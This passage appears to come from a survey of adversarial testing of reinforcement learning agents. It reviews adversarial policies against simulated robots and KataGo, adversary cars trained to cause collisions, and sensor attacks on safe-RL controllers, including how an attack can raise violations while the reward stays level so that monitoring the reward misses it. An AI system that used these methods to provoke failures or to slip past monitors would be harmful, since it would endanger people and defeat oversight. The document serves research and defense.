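Looking unfamiliar was not enough to beat the runner, and the adversary had to find the particular positions that made the runner fail. Gleave and colleagues tested this with a blocker that moved at random and another that didn't move at all, and each won less than 1% of games. In the penalty shootout, though, these two opponents won 30% to 50%.

They also hid the blocker from the runner by replacing the blocker's observed position with a typical starting position. The table gives the share of games the blocker won.

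| Blocker | Runner sees the blocker | Blocker's position hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | At most 1% |

Blinding the runner makes it much worse against an ordinary blocker but nearly unbeatable against the adversary. This is the best evidence that the adversary wins by affecting what the runner sees rather than by blocking it. It also shows non-transitivity in a game that looks like a straightforward contest of skill. The attack worked much less well in four-legged sumo, where the agent observes 15 numbers describing its opponent's body instead of 24. Gleave and colleagues take this as evidence that more observations give an adversary more to manipulate, but the two kinds of robot also differ in other ways, such as how easily they fall over.

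Training the runner further against its adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to around 10%, but the runner forgot how to play against the ordinary blocker. Mixing both opponents into the extra training reduced the forgetting, though the ordinary blocker still won 57% of games, up from 48% before the extra training. New adversaries trained against the retrained runners won at least as often as the first one had, and they also beat the original runner.

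The new adversaries won by lying on the ground and tripping the runner, whereas the first had won without touching it. Gleave and colleagues find this somewhat encouraging because the extra training seems to have protected the runner from attacks that merely confuse it. That's a fair point, but the runner still lost just as often.

These results show that the agents were not at a global equilibrium, though they could have been at a local one. The results might also just show that the agents weren't very good. Keeping a simulated humanoid upright is hard, and a player with shaky balance gives an opponent a lot to exploit.

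### KataGo

That is much harder to say about KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang and colleagues attacked it. KataGo learned through self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search then explores how the game might continue. Go should also suit self-play. According to the overview *Reinforcement Learning*, self-play provably converges in zero-sum games where both players see everything, but it can oscillate in games with hidden information, such as poker.

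Wang and colleagues assumed that the attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. Anyone with a copy of the program has at least this much access. KataGo stayed fixed, and the adversary started from a random network. During its own search, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It trained against early versions of KataGo first, then later ones, and finally the latest version with increasing amounts of search.

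The first adversary exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules that KataGo had trained on. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took only 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo so that it could not pass until passing could no longer change the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

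A second adversary, trained against the patched program, found a more serious weakness. Its training used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's. The results below are against the latest KataGo without the patch. The first column gives the number of visits per move, which is how many steps KataGo's search takes before it chooses a move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
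|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps, but not nearly enough to make KataGo robust. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits per move. At 10 million visits, a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. They also took five games that KataGo had lost at a million visits per move, went back to the last position in each where it could still have won, and gave it a billion visits. It chose a losing move in all five.

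The weakness involves groups of stones that form a closed loop. The adversary gets KataGo to build such a group around a few of the adversary's apparently dead stones, then slowly surrounds it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the group. In the game that Wang and colleagues analyze most closely, KataGo could have saved the group with simple moves that someone who had played for only a few months might have found. KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested that programs like it have difficulty judging the status of these groups, which are normally very rare. Self-play seems not to have covered these positions well enough, since two copies of KataGo seldom produce them.

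The adversary is bad at Go. One of its creators, a novice, beat it, and it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level, after more than 2,300 games on a public server. Yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Because the adversary is such a weak player, its wins suggest a flaw in KataGo rather than greater overall skill at Go.

People can use the attack too. Another member of the team, an expert player, studied the adversary's games and then won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without any help from a computer. They even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would practically never lose. Others have since beaten several different Go programs in the same way. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had used it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited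 this weakness before. A long clean record among ordinary users is therefore poor evidence that a system can't be exploited. (KataGo's developers have since added such positions to its training, with mixed results.)

Wang and colleagues treat this as evidence against the spinning top hypothesis, and it does go against the reading that a superhuman program should be close to the tip. But the tip is where the equilibrium is, and beating professionals doesn't prove that a program is near it. Czarnecki and colleagues themselves warn that learning algorithms may find policies that satisfy their training objective but are highly exploitable, and that cycles may affect algorithms more than people. The hypothesis might be right about Go, and we could still learn very little about KataGo from it, because we can't measure how close KataGo is to the tip.

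### Evidence in favor of plain self-play

We can measure this in smaller games. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, wrote software that computes exact exploitability in five games with hidden information: a version of Liar's Dice, and two versions each of tic-tac-toe and the board game Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. Each game has 6 million to 27 million situations that a player can distinguish, compared with 936 in Leduc Hold'em, which most earlier comparisons used.

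They compared seven algorithms. Four were specialized methods for this kind of game, including Heinrich and Silver's. The other three were policy-gradient methods run in ordinary self-play. Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy directly towards actions that have worked well. For each game, every algorithm got three runs at each of 50 settings, then ten new runs at each of its five best settings, for a total of 7,000 runs across all games. The policy-gradient methods matched or beat the specialized ones in exploitability and head-to-head play. Many researchers had believed the specialized methods were better, with good reason, because naive self-play can cycle.

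The likely explanation is randomness. One of the three, magnetic mirror descent, chooses its next policy by

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{A\sim\pi}[q(A)] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho) - \tfrac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t).$$

Here $q(A)$ is the estimated value of action $A$, and KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The term with $\eta$ keeps the new policy close to the current one. The term with $\alpha$ pulls it towards a reference policy $\rho$, which might choose all actions equally often. In rock-paper-scissors, this pull stops the agent from switching entirely to paper when its opponent leans towards rock, so the cycle can shrink instead of repeating forever. The other two methods have a similar bonus for randomness. The best average results came with a bonus between 0.05 and 0.2, while popular software libraries set it between 0 and 0.01 by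 default. Plain self-play may have failed in earlier studies because it was run with the wrong settings.

Rudolph and colleagues caution that four of their five games are much alike, that they tested only one specialized method of each type, and that they stopped every run at 10 million steps, when exploitability was probably still falling. Their policies could also still be exploited. In a check on their code, magnetic mirror descent ended with an exploitability of about 0.14 in one of the tic-tac-toe games and 0.20 in one of the Hex games, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. An exploitability of 0.20 means that the opponent best able to exploit the policy wins about 60% of games if there are no draws. Losing 97.3% of games, as KataGo did, corresponds to about 0.95 on the same scale.

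These results mostly concern different failures from KataGo's. Rudolph and colleagues show that plain self-play, with enough randomness, can limit cycling. Randomness probably also helps with coverage in a game on a three-by-three board, where an agent that sometimes plays odd moves will reach most kinds of position. But Go has around $10^{172}$ possible states, so occasional odd moves are unlikely to produce a large circular group that an opponent is slowly surrounding.

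### Lost games and broken constraints

The robots and KataGo had no safety constraint, only the objective of winning, which the adversaries attacked. Their defeats still count against relying on self-play for safety. Every self-play opponent gained by making the agent lose, over hundreds of millions of timesteps in the robots' case, yet the agents remained easy to beat. Self-play would test a safety constraint even less if no training opponent gained from making the agent break it.

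This inference could fail, because obeying a constraint can be much easier than winning. A Go player has to find one of a few good moves among hundreds, but a car can usually just stop. An agent with a simple safe fallback might lose every game without ever committing a violation, like a car that always waits at the junction.

The win rates also can't be used as violation rates. Suppose the constraint in You Shall Not Pass were that the robots must not touch. The first adversary, which won without contact, would have caused no violations, and the later ones, which tripped the runner, would have caused many, even though their win rates were about the same. If the constraint were that the agent must not fall over, the closest figure to a violation rate would be the 88% of games in which the sumo wrestler fell. But falling is also how a wrestler loses, and a proper comparison would require data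 on how often it fell against ordinary opponents.

The finding that the failures were preventable carries over better to safety. If we count each defeat as a violation, the runner's violation rate was 86% against the adversary, but at most 1% when its view of the opponent was hidden. At least 85 percentage points of that rate were therefore avoidable with the same body and network. KataGo also passed up moves that would have saved its stones. A safety failure of this kind would be hard to blame on an unbeatable opponent.

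Training also rewarded these adversaries only for winning, so it did not encourage them to find violations in games that the agent won.

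## Opponents and attackers that provoke violations

An adversary meant to test whether an agent keeps to its constraint should be rewarded when the agent violates it. Researchers have tried this with attackers that act as ordinary participants, usually by driving another car, and with attackers that tamper only with what the agent senses.

### A lead car that learns to cause collisions

In the car-following experiment by Kuutti and colleagues, the adversary in the lead car earned more the closer the other car followed. Its reward at each step was

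$$\min\left(\frac{1}{t_h},\,100\right),$$

where $t_h$ is the time headway, the distance between the cars divided by the follower's speed. A follower two seconds behind was worth 0.5 per step, and a follower half a second behind was worth 2. The adversary could brake at up to 6 m/s² and accelerate at up to 2 m/s². It observed how the follower moved but nothing about its network.

Both followers had already completed ten hours of simulated driving without a collision, behind lead cars that followed scripted maneuvers, including emergency ones, at 17 to 40 m/s. The imitation learner seemed safer in that test, since it never came closer than 23.8 m to the car in front, while the car trained by reinforcement learning came within 7.8 m. But in 50,000 episodes against each follower, across all the speed ranges, the adversaries caused 11,227 collisions with the imitation learner and 16 with the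 reinforcement learner.

The ordinary test was also much shorter, at ten hours, so raw collision counts can mislead. When the lead car had to stay between 17 and 30 m/s, the adversary drove for an average of 563 episodes, or 47 hours, before its first collision with the imitation learner. After that, about a quarter of its episodes ended in a collision. At that rate, a trained adversary would have caused about 30 collisions in ten hours (120 episodes), while the scripted cars caused none. But the reinforcement learner's 16 collisions came to about one per 130 hours in the speed ranges where they happened, so a ten-hour test could easily have had none by chance.

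The imitation learner aimed for a headway of two seconds and kept accelerating whenever the headway was longer, even if the car in front was braking. Suppose it drives at 25 m/s, 60 m behind a car doing 15 m/s. The headway is 60/25 = 2.4 seconds, so the learner speeds up even though the gap is shrinking by 10 m every second.

One adversary exploited this by alternating between high and low speeds until the follower was accelerating hard towards it, then braking as hard as it could. Another slowed both cars down, accelerated away and waited for the follower to chase it before braking. This is much like the feint at the junction, because the lead car does speed up and the follower sees it correctly. Each training run tended to settle on one trick, so a developer who trained a single adversary would have seen only part of the problem.

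Most of these collisions were probably preventable. The reinforcement learner drove under the same limits and had no collisions in the 17–30 m/s range, where its headway stayed near two seconds. However, it faced an adversary trained against it rather than the ones that beat the imitation learner. Kuutti and colleagues varied the road's friction without letting either car observe it, which may have made some collisions harder to avoid.

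### Adversaries at a junction and on a highway

In *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving*, Sharif and Marijan (2021) trained two cars to cross a T-junction in the driving simulator CARLA, using only camera images. They then froze both cars' policies and trained a third car against one of them for 101 episodes. They tried two reward functions for this adversary. Both rewarded progress and speed and gave a small bonus for leaving the road, and one also gave a large bonus for collisions. The table gives each car's rate of collision with other cars, from 0 to 1, averaged over 50 test episodes.

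| Agent | No adversary | Adversary rewarded for collisions | Adversary rewarded for leaving the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Car 2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Both agents went from no collisions to many, including collisions with each other. The adversary had trained against only one of them, so its behavior also worked against an unfamiliar car. However, Sharif and Marijan compare these figures with tests that had no adversary, rather than tests with an ordinary third driver, so some of the increase may come from extra traffic.

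The adversary that earned nothing for collisions caused more of them, and sooner, than the one rewarded for them. Its collisions came after about 14 seconds on average, compared with 60 seconds for one agent and 28 for the other with the rewarded adversary. One likely reason is that the rewarded adversary learned badly, since its reward fluctuated throughout its short training. It could also earn its collision bonus by hitting roadside objects, without touching either agent. Rewarding an adversary for violations therefore doesn't guarantee that it will find the worst ones, and a badly trained attacker can cause fewer collisions than a reckless driver that isn't rewarded for hitting the agent.

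In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025) trained an agent among rule-based drivers on a simulated highway, then trained an adversary against it with a more carefully designed reward. The adversary earned 1 if only the agent crashed, 0.5 if both crashed and −1 if only the adversary crashed. This reward favors tactics such as making the agent swerve into a third car, although ramming the agent still earns 0.5.

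The paper reports that the agent's reward fell but gives no collision rates, with or without the adversary. The fall is hard to interpret because the agent could have crashed and lost the rest of the episode, or just got stuck behind a slow car. A collision itself subtracts 1 point, the same amount the agent earns from two steps of fast driving.

### Keeping the adversary within limits

We learn little about an agent from violations caused by an adversary that can do anything. In *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents*, Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2019) therefore look for an adversary that obeys its own rule $\varphi$, such as a speed limit, while making the agent break its safety rule $\psi$. Both rules are written in temporal logic, a formal language for describing what happens over time. For any run of the simulation, the logic gives each rule a number that is negative if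 the run breaks the rule and increases as the run satisfies it by a wider margin. Qin and colleagues automatically turn these numbers into the adversary's reward, so the adversary can learn before it causes its first violation.

They use a small grid game to explain why the adversary should be a policy instead of a fixed list of moves. The agent runs away from a pursuer, which traps it in the top left corner by moving up three times and left twice. The same five moves would have failed if the agent had started in that corner and the pursuer in the opposite one, but a policy can respond to where the agent is. In two driving problems, one with a lead car and one with a merging car, they report that their adversaries, with no further training, still caused violations after changes to the agent.

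Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity*, let the tester choose how hostile the other driver is. Leaving out penalties for bad driving and a term for collisions, the driver's reward is

$$\sin(\alpha)\,r_{\text{adv}} + \cos(\alpha)\,r_{\text{eff}},$$

where $r_{\text{adv}}$ measures how much it disturbs the tested car and $r_{\text{eff}}$ how efficiently it drives. At $\alpha = 0$ it is just a driver in a hurry, and at $\alpha = \pi/2$ it cares only about interfering. A developer could raise $\alpha$ gradually to see where the agent starts to fail. But Guo and colleagues did not want their driver to cause collisions, so even its most hostile setting isn't a search for the worst-case cost.

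Another approach is to let the attacker do what it likes and sort the collisions afterwards. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) describes language models that design traffic scenarios meant to end in a collision. It labels a collision avoidable if, at any sampled moment shortly beforehand, the tested car had at least 5 m of space to the side or more space ahead than

$$\frac{v^2}{2 \times 6.5} + 1.5 \text{ meters},$$

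which is 18.8 m at 15 m/s. The avoidable-collision rate was 39.8% for CARLA's built-in autopilot and 84.1% for a learned driving policy in the same setup. In a different setup the autopilot's rate was 80.3%, so the gap between the two controllers may not mean much. The label is also generous, because it leaves no time to react and counts space to the side even when the car is going too fast to use it.

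Few studies reward another participant for the agent's violations and then report how often violations happen with and without that participant. The studies by Kuutti and colleagues and by Sharif and Marijan come closest. *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods* (2021) describes a grid-world agent that faces patrolling opponents and an opponent that learns alongside it, but no opponent trained against the agent after the agent has finished learning. Ganguly and colleagues allow the opponent to try to make the agent violate its constraint instead of lowering its reward, but their study is theoretical and covers how to learn against such an opponent.

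The cars in the driving experiments learned from examples or rewards, sometimes with a penalty for collisions, but not from a separate cost budget. We therefore have little direct evidence about what happens when a participant tries to exploit an agent trained with the constrained methods described earlier. Attackers have tested such agents mainly through their sensors.

### Tempting problems

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, start from the fact that a policy can often earn more reward by breaking a constraint. They call a problem tempting if some policy earns more reward than the best policy within the budget, which it can only do by breaking the constraint.

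An optimal agent in a tempting problem also has no safety margin. Suppose a careful policy earns 10 with an expected cost of 0.02, a risky one earns 14 with an expected cost of 0.20, and the budget is 0.05. An agent that follows the risky policy one time in six has an expected cost of 0.05 and earns 10.67 on average. Following the risky policy less often would earn less. Liu and colleagues prove that the optimal policy uses up the budget if the agent may randomize in this way.

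Their attacker can shift each number in the agent's observation by at most $\epsilon$. If the true state is $s$, the agent sees $\nu(s)$ and acts on that. From the outside, an agent with corrupted sensors behaves just like an agent with good sensors and a different policy, which we can write as $\pi\circ\nu$. The argument about tempting policies then applies to the attacked agent too. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy within the budget,

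$$J_R(\pi^*\circ\nu) > J_R(\pi^*) \quad\text{implies}\quad J_C(\pi^*\circ\nu) > d.$$

An attacker can therefore cause violations without knowing anything about the constraint. It only has to trick the agent into earning more.

Liu and colleagues tested this on simulated robots trained with a Lagrangian method. The Run tasks reward the robots for speed but require them to stay in a corridor and under a speed limit. The Circle tasks reward them for following a circle wider than the safe region. At each step, the attacker picked the altered observation that led to the action with the highest estimated future reward.

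| Task | Reward, no attack | Reward, attacked | Cost, no attack | Cost, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 | 625 | 0.2 | 184 |
| Drone-Run | 346 | 359 | 0 | 79 |
| Ant-Run | 703 | 714 | 1.3 | 121 |
| Car-Circle | 447 | 296 | 1.3 | 89 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 | 122 | 4.6 | 20 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 | 232 | 4.5 | 81 |

Cost rose in all six tasks, and reward also rose in four of them. In the other two, Car-Circle and Drone-Circle, the attacker failed to raise the reward, so the theorem does not apply, but the robots still violated the constraint.

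A second attacker aimed directly at violations by picking the action with the highest estimated future cost. It did about as well in both Car-Run and Drone-Run but clearly worse in three other tasks. A later robot experiment in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) suggests why it didn't do better. The robot's cost estimates were nearly flat while it stayed within its budget, so an attacker following them mostly just slowed the robot down. An agent that rarely breaks its constraint produces few examples from which to estimate cost, but its reward estimates can still guide an attacker towards danger.

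### Attacking reward is a poor way to find violations

Most earlier attacks on reinforcement learning tried to make the agent perform badly. Liu and colleagues tested a standard attack that makes the agent's actions as different as possible from its normal ones. It lowered reward effectively but often did little to increase safety violations, since a robot that performs badly may never get near the boundary. In Car-Circle, it caused fewer violations than random noise.

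Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, avoided this problem by giving their adversary a reward of 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. At each step, the adversary chose a target acceleration for the car, then searched for a small change to the car's observations that would produce it. They tested the adversary on left turns across oncoming traffic.

A car trained with a Lagrangian method had no collisions in 200 clean test episodes. Its collision rate was 1.4% with $\epsilon = 0.01$, 83% with $\epsilon = 0.03$ and 92% with $\epsilon = 0.05$. In one closely examined episode, the collisions of several agents happened around steps 15 to 20, after many small errors had added up.

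These attackers could use the victim's own network to calculate their perturbations. Fan, Jiang and colleagues show that an attacker doesn't need that access. Their attacker had only 20 recordings of an agent driving safely, plus a simulator for the same task. It used these to learn a rough model of which states the agent avoids, a substitute for the agent's policy and a model of how the robot moves. It planned its perturbations using these learned models, then applied them to the real agent.

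The attack was also tested on a small robot car driving around an indoor track. The car left the track in 17 of 19 attacked runs, compared with none of 20 runs without an attack and none of 5 with random noise of the same size. However, the attack required access to the robot's software, because it altered the processed camera signal rather than anything in front of the camera.

### Compromised teammates

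Zhu and colleagues extended sensor attacks to teams by attacking four safe multi-agent algorithms in three sets of simulations, covering walking robots, a robot hand and highway driving. The attacker had white-box access, so it could read the agents' policies and their estimates of future cost. It tampered with the observations of a few randomly chosen agents.

The uncompromised agents might notice trouble and compensate, so the attack allows for this. It first chooses actions $a_M$ for the compromised agents by solving

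$$\max_{a_M}\;\min_{v}\; Q_C(s,\,a_M,\,a_U + v),$$

where $Q_C$ estimates the team's future cost, $a_U$ stands for the other agents' normal actions and $v$ is a small correction that they might make. It then searches for slightly false observations that lead the compromised agents to choose $a_M$. The table shows the results for a robot hand controlled by six agents, three of them compromised. MAPPO-Lagrangian adjusts the price of a violation during training, and MACPO is a multi-agent version of CPO.

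| Algorithm | Reward, no attack | Reward, attacked | Cost, no attack | Cost, random noise | Cost, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 618.7 | 626.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.4 |
| WCMASAC | 632.9 | 634.9 | 7.2 | 8.1 | 26.3 |
| HASAC-Lagrangian | 542.7 | 552.4 | 26.9 | 46.9 | 46.8 |
| MACPO | 526.3 | 537.6 | 66.1 | 128.8 | 129.8 |

MAPPO-Lagrangian gives the clearest evidence of exploitation. It had no violations in clean tests or with random noise of the same size, so its cost of 21.4 under attack must come from the attacker's choice of errors. MACPO's cost nearly doubled under attack, but random noise had almost the same effect. The same is true of HASAC-Lagrangian, so these two teams cope badly with faulty sensors in general. Unlike random noise, which lowered the reward of all four teams by 3% to 8%, the attack concealed its effect by leaving reward slightly above its clean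 level.

Zhu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the extra cost from attacking a single step. The bound grows with the square of the number of compromised agents, but the measured cost grew more slowly. For MAPPO-Lagrangian, it was 8.3 with one compromised agent, 10.7 with two and 21.4 with three. Growth with the square would have brought it to about 75 with three.

They also suggest that safety constraints may make a team easier to attack, because agents that coordinate to stay within shared limits become more predictable. This is plausible, but all four algorithms they attacked were trained with constraints. Testing the idea would require attacking similar teams trained without constraints.

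### Why watching the reward doesn't help

An operator who can't inspect every decision might watch the agent's reward and investigate if it drops. This would catch attacks that make the agent incompetent, but it misses attacks on the constraint because the constrained problem keeps cost out of the reward. In a tempting problem, breaking the constraint even increases the reward. At the junction, an agent tricked by an attacker into going too often would usually cross faster, so its average speed could improve while it collided more often. Something like this happened in the left-turn experiment by Fan, Wei and colleagues, where, with $\epsilon = 0.03$, the Lagrangian-trained car's average speed rose from 13.1 to 13.6 m/s and its collision rate rose from 0 to 83%.

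In a driving simulation by Fan, Jiang and colleagues, attacks of three strengths raised the cost, which counted speeding, from 0.01 to as much as 11.93. The reward stayed between 246.7 and 255.8, close to the 256.5 earned without an attack. Their drone example is less convincing, because the drone earned 1,137 without an attack and an operator who knew that figure would have seen a large drop. They note that, among the attacks, the drone's reward rose from 829 to 964 as stronger attacks pushed its cost from 8.7 to 256.

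A theorem by Liu and colleagues suggests that if an agent already earns the most reward it can within its budget, a lasting increase in reward is evidence of a violation. In practice, trained agents aren't exactly optimal, and the increase may be too small to notice. For MAPPO-Lagrangian it was 7.9 points, while episode rewards under attack had a spread of about 37. If that spread is a standard deviation, an operator would need about 90 episodes for the average to be two standard errors above its level without an attack. The rise in cost from 0 to 21.4 would be obvious much sooner, and Zhu and colleagues recommend monitoring cost alongside reward.

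Total cost can also understate violations if a violation or crash ends the episode. In another drone task, Fan, Jiang and colleagues found that stronger attacks raised the cost per step from 0.092 to 0.264 and the share of episodes that ended early from 4% to 94%. The drone broke its constraint more often, but its total cost fell at the highest attack strengths because the episodes were shorter. Early endings may also explain Drone-Circle's low reward and modest cost under attack in Liu and colleagues' results.

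### From sensor attacks to opponents

*Adversarial Policies* points out that an attacker usually can't edit what reaches the agent's network. A hostile driver can only move their own car, and the agent sees that movement correctly. Sensor attacks make the agent misjudge the present, such as how close another car is, while a feint, such as slowing down to mislead the agent, makes it misjudge what will happen next. Checking the camera against radar might expose a false reading, but with a feint it would only confirm that the other car has slowed down.

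Resisting sensor attacks therefore doesn't imply resisting opponents. Liu and colleagues prove that altering a single observation can raise expected cost by at most

$$2L\epsilon\left(p_s C_m + \frac{\gamma\, C_m}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

Here $L$ measures how sharply the agent's behavior changes with what it observes, $p_s$ is the highest probability that any action leads directly to an unsafe state, $C_m$ is the highest cost of a single step, and $\gamma$ discounts later costs. An agent that ignores its observations has $L = 0$, so no sensor attack can affect it, but other agents still can. For example, if a car pulls out at every junction without looking, any driver who keeps going can hit it.

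Conversely, a car that waits whenever it sees another vehicle is safe from the feint, but an attacker who could hide vehicles from its sensors could send it into traffic. A safety filter, which replaces dangerous actions, would fail in the same way if it relied on the same sensors.

The link between reward and cost isn't guaranteed to hold against a new opponent either, because the theorem compares policies in the same world and a new opponent changes that world. If other drivers start making way for the agent, its reward goes up without any violations. Reward and cost could still rise together when an opponent attacks, for instance if the agent learned to accept smaller gaps and the opponent kept offering them, but this would depend on the opponent's options.

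Sensor attacks show that an agent can stay within its budget in clean tests and still commit a violation after a small misjudgment. An opponent can cause that misjudgment only through its own visible behavior, so a collision rate of 83% or 92% under sensor tampering is weak evidence of how often an opponent could do so.

The team experiments come closer to the question. An agent with working sensors sees its compromised teammates correctly, and to it they are participants that have started to behave dangerously. But Zhu and colleagues report cost only for the whole team, so we can't tell how much of MAPPO-Lagrangian's cost of 21.4 came from the three agents with working sensors.

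## Robustness to known attacks and to new ones

After finding an attack, a developer would naturally train the agent against it and repeat the test. Suppose the attack at the junction is a car that slows to walking pace and accelerates as soon as the agent moves. If that attack now fails, the developer may conclude that the agent resists this exact maneuver. A stronger conclusion is that the agent also resists variants, such as a car that slows down less or accelerates later. The strongest is that it resists a new adversary that was trained against the finished agent, was never used in the agent's own training, and can use any tactic that works.

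Repeating the old test supports only the first conclusion. The second requires varying the attack, and the third requires training a new adversary.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) ran all of these tests on Go programs. They examined three defenses against the attack on circular groups that Wang and colleagues had used to beat KataGo.

### Why Go should be easy to defend

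Attacks should be easier to defend against in Go than in driving or conversation. Go programs play far better than people, and an opponent can only pass or place a stone on a legal point, so it has far fewer ways to attack than in those settings. The game is also zero-sum, so a program shouldn't have to play worse to become harder to exploit. Novices can quickly learn to defend against the circular attack, which suggests that a superhuman program could too. Losing at Go isn't a safety violation, but if a defense can't stop new attacks in Go, we should doubt that it would work in driving or conversation.

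Tseng and colleagues judge a defense in three ways. One is **human robustness**, which means that an opponent can't provoke losing mistakes that a person would avoid. They imagine an all-knowing observer who picks moments at which a person of ordinary skill takes over from the program. If that person would reliably turn losses into wins, the program isn't human-robust. This partly solves the problem of hindsight in defining preventable violations, because the person chooses moves without hindsight, even though the observer uses it to pick the moments.

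**Training-compute robustness** is the least computation needed to train an adversary that beats the agent:

$$R_p(\pi) = \min_{\mu}\,\{\,c(\mu) : \Pr(\mu \text{ beats } \pi) \ge 1-p\,\}.$$

Here $c(\mu)$ is the compute used to train adversary $\mu$, which may use no more computation per move than the agent does. A copy of the agent wins half its games against the original, so $R_{0.5}$ can't exceed the compute used to train the agent. Any successful attack lowers this upper bound, but failed attacks don't give a lower bound, since an untried method might need less compute.

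**Inference-compute robustness** is how quickly the agent's results improve when it has more time to think during a game.

### Training on hand-built positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the original attack. KataGo played both sides in these games, so it learned how such positions turn out without playing against the adversary. The developers added more positions as Go players found other circular arrangements, and the share of games starting from them grew to a few tenths of a percent.

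This worked against the original attack. According to the project website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the May 2023 network won 94.1% of 2,000 games against the original adversary without search. Later networks never lost to it.

KataGo remained vulnerable to variants of the attack. Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further against the May 2023 network, and it won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues trained that adversary further, and it won 65% of games against the December 2023 network with the same amount of search. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the new attack to the training data, and by May the attack's win rate had fallen to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another version, which builds a larger, oblong loop, and it won 75% of games against the May 2024 network.

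Further training raised the original adversary's win rate from 0% back up to 92%, using 8% as much computation as the defense. The 92% must come from games with less search, since no adversary won more than 75% of games against these networks at 4,096 positions per move. The 8% matches the ratio between the roughly 1,450 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor) it took to turn the original adversary into the large-loop one and the 18,400 or so that KataGo's training used between the start of the defense and May 2024. Over 99% of KataGo's games in that period were ordinary self-play, so the second figure overstates the computation spent on the defense. The last step of the attack, training the large-loop adversary from the one for the May 2023 network, took only 293 GPU-days, and its win rate was still rising when training stopped.

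All of these adversaries were trained from one that could already carry out the circular attack, so it isn't surprising that they found variants of it. To look for a different attack, Tseng and colleagues went back to an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned the circular attack. Trained against the December 2023 network, it found what they call the gift attack. KataGo gives away two stones, apparently to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. One of the adversary's dead groups then comes back to life. The adversary won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, and training it took 6% as much computation as training KataGo.

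KataGo had trained under this rule, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves the rule forbids, so the mistake can't be due to missing information. After the developer added positions from this attack as well, the May 2024 network lost none of 200 games against it.

### Nine rounds of attack and defense

A developer could also try to run through the possible attacks before anyone else does. Tseng and colleagues started with the 2022 version of KataGo, before any of this training, and alternated between improving a defender and improving an attacker:

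1. The defender trained until its win rate leveled off, with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself.
2. The attacker then trained against a frozen copy of the new defender, which searched more and more positions per move as the attacker improved.

They repeated this nine times, then tested every attacker against every defender. The table simplifies the results for the first three rounds, when the defender searched at least 16 positions per move. Each cell shows which side usually won.

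| | Original adversary | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 | Attacker 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender 1 | Defender | Attacker | Attacker | Attacker |
| Defender 2 | Defender | Defender | Attacker | Attacker |
| Defender 3 | Defender | Defender | Defender | Attacker |

Defenders beat the attackers they trained against and all earlier ones, but usually lose to the next attacker. A developer who tests only against known attacks therefore sees only the defender's wins. If opponents can adapt after deployment, the agent will face that next attacker.

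Old attacks don't start working again, as they would if the players were cycling through strategies as in rock-paper-scissors. Each defender's training data still included games from every earlier round, which probably helped. The defenders improved, but after nine rounds there were still new attacks to find. Known attacks also still worked occasionally. The last defender lost about 3% of its training games to attacker 8, which might be too many for an agent with a strict limit on safety failures.

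Attacker 9 won 59% of games against defender 9 when the defender searched 4,096 positions per move, and 42% when it searched 65,536. Training attacker 9 and all its predecessors took 26% as much computation as training the defender, so the defender's $R_{0.5}$ is at most 26% of its own training computation. But the undefended 2022 KataGo won 66% of games against defender 9 with equal search, because the extra training had made the defender slightly weaker at ordinary Go. The 59% win rate alone therefore doesn't prove that attacker 9 found an exploit. The better evidence is that attacker 9 won with a much smaller network and only 600 steps of search, by provoking mistakes that an amateur would avoid.

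Attackers 5, 6 and 8 were exceptions to the pattern in the table and did poorly against the defenders they had trained against. A developer who stopped after one of those rounds could easily have concluded that the defense had worked. However, attacker 9 later beat all nine defenders, even when the defenders searched heavily. Tseng and colleagues think the three weak attackers had got stuck on poor strategies, and that their targets were no more robust than defender 9. Two of the three had also trained for a relatively short time.

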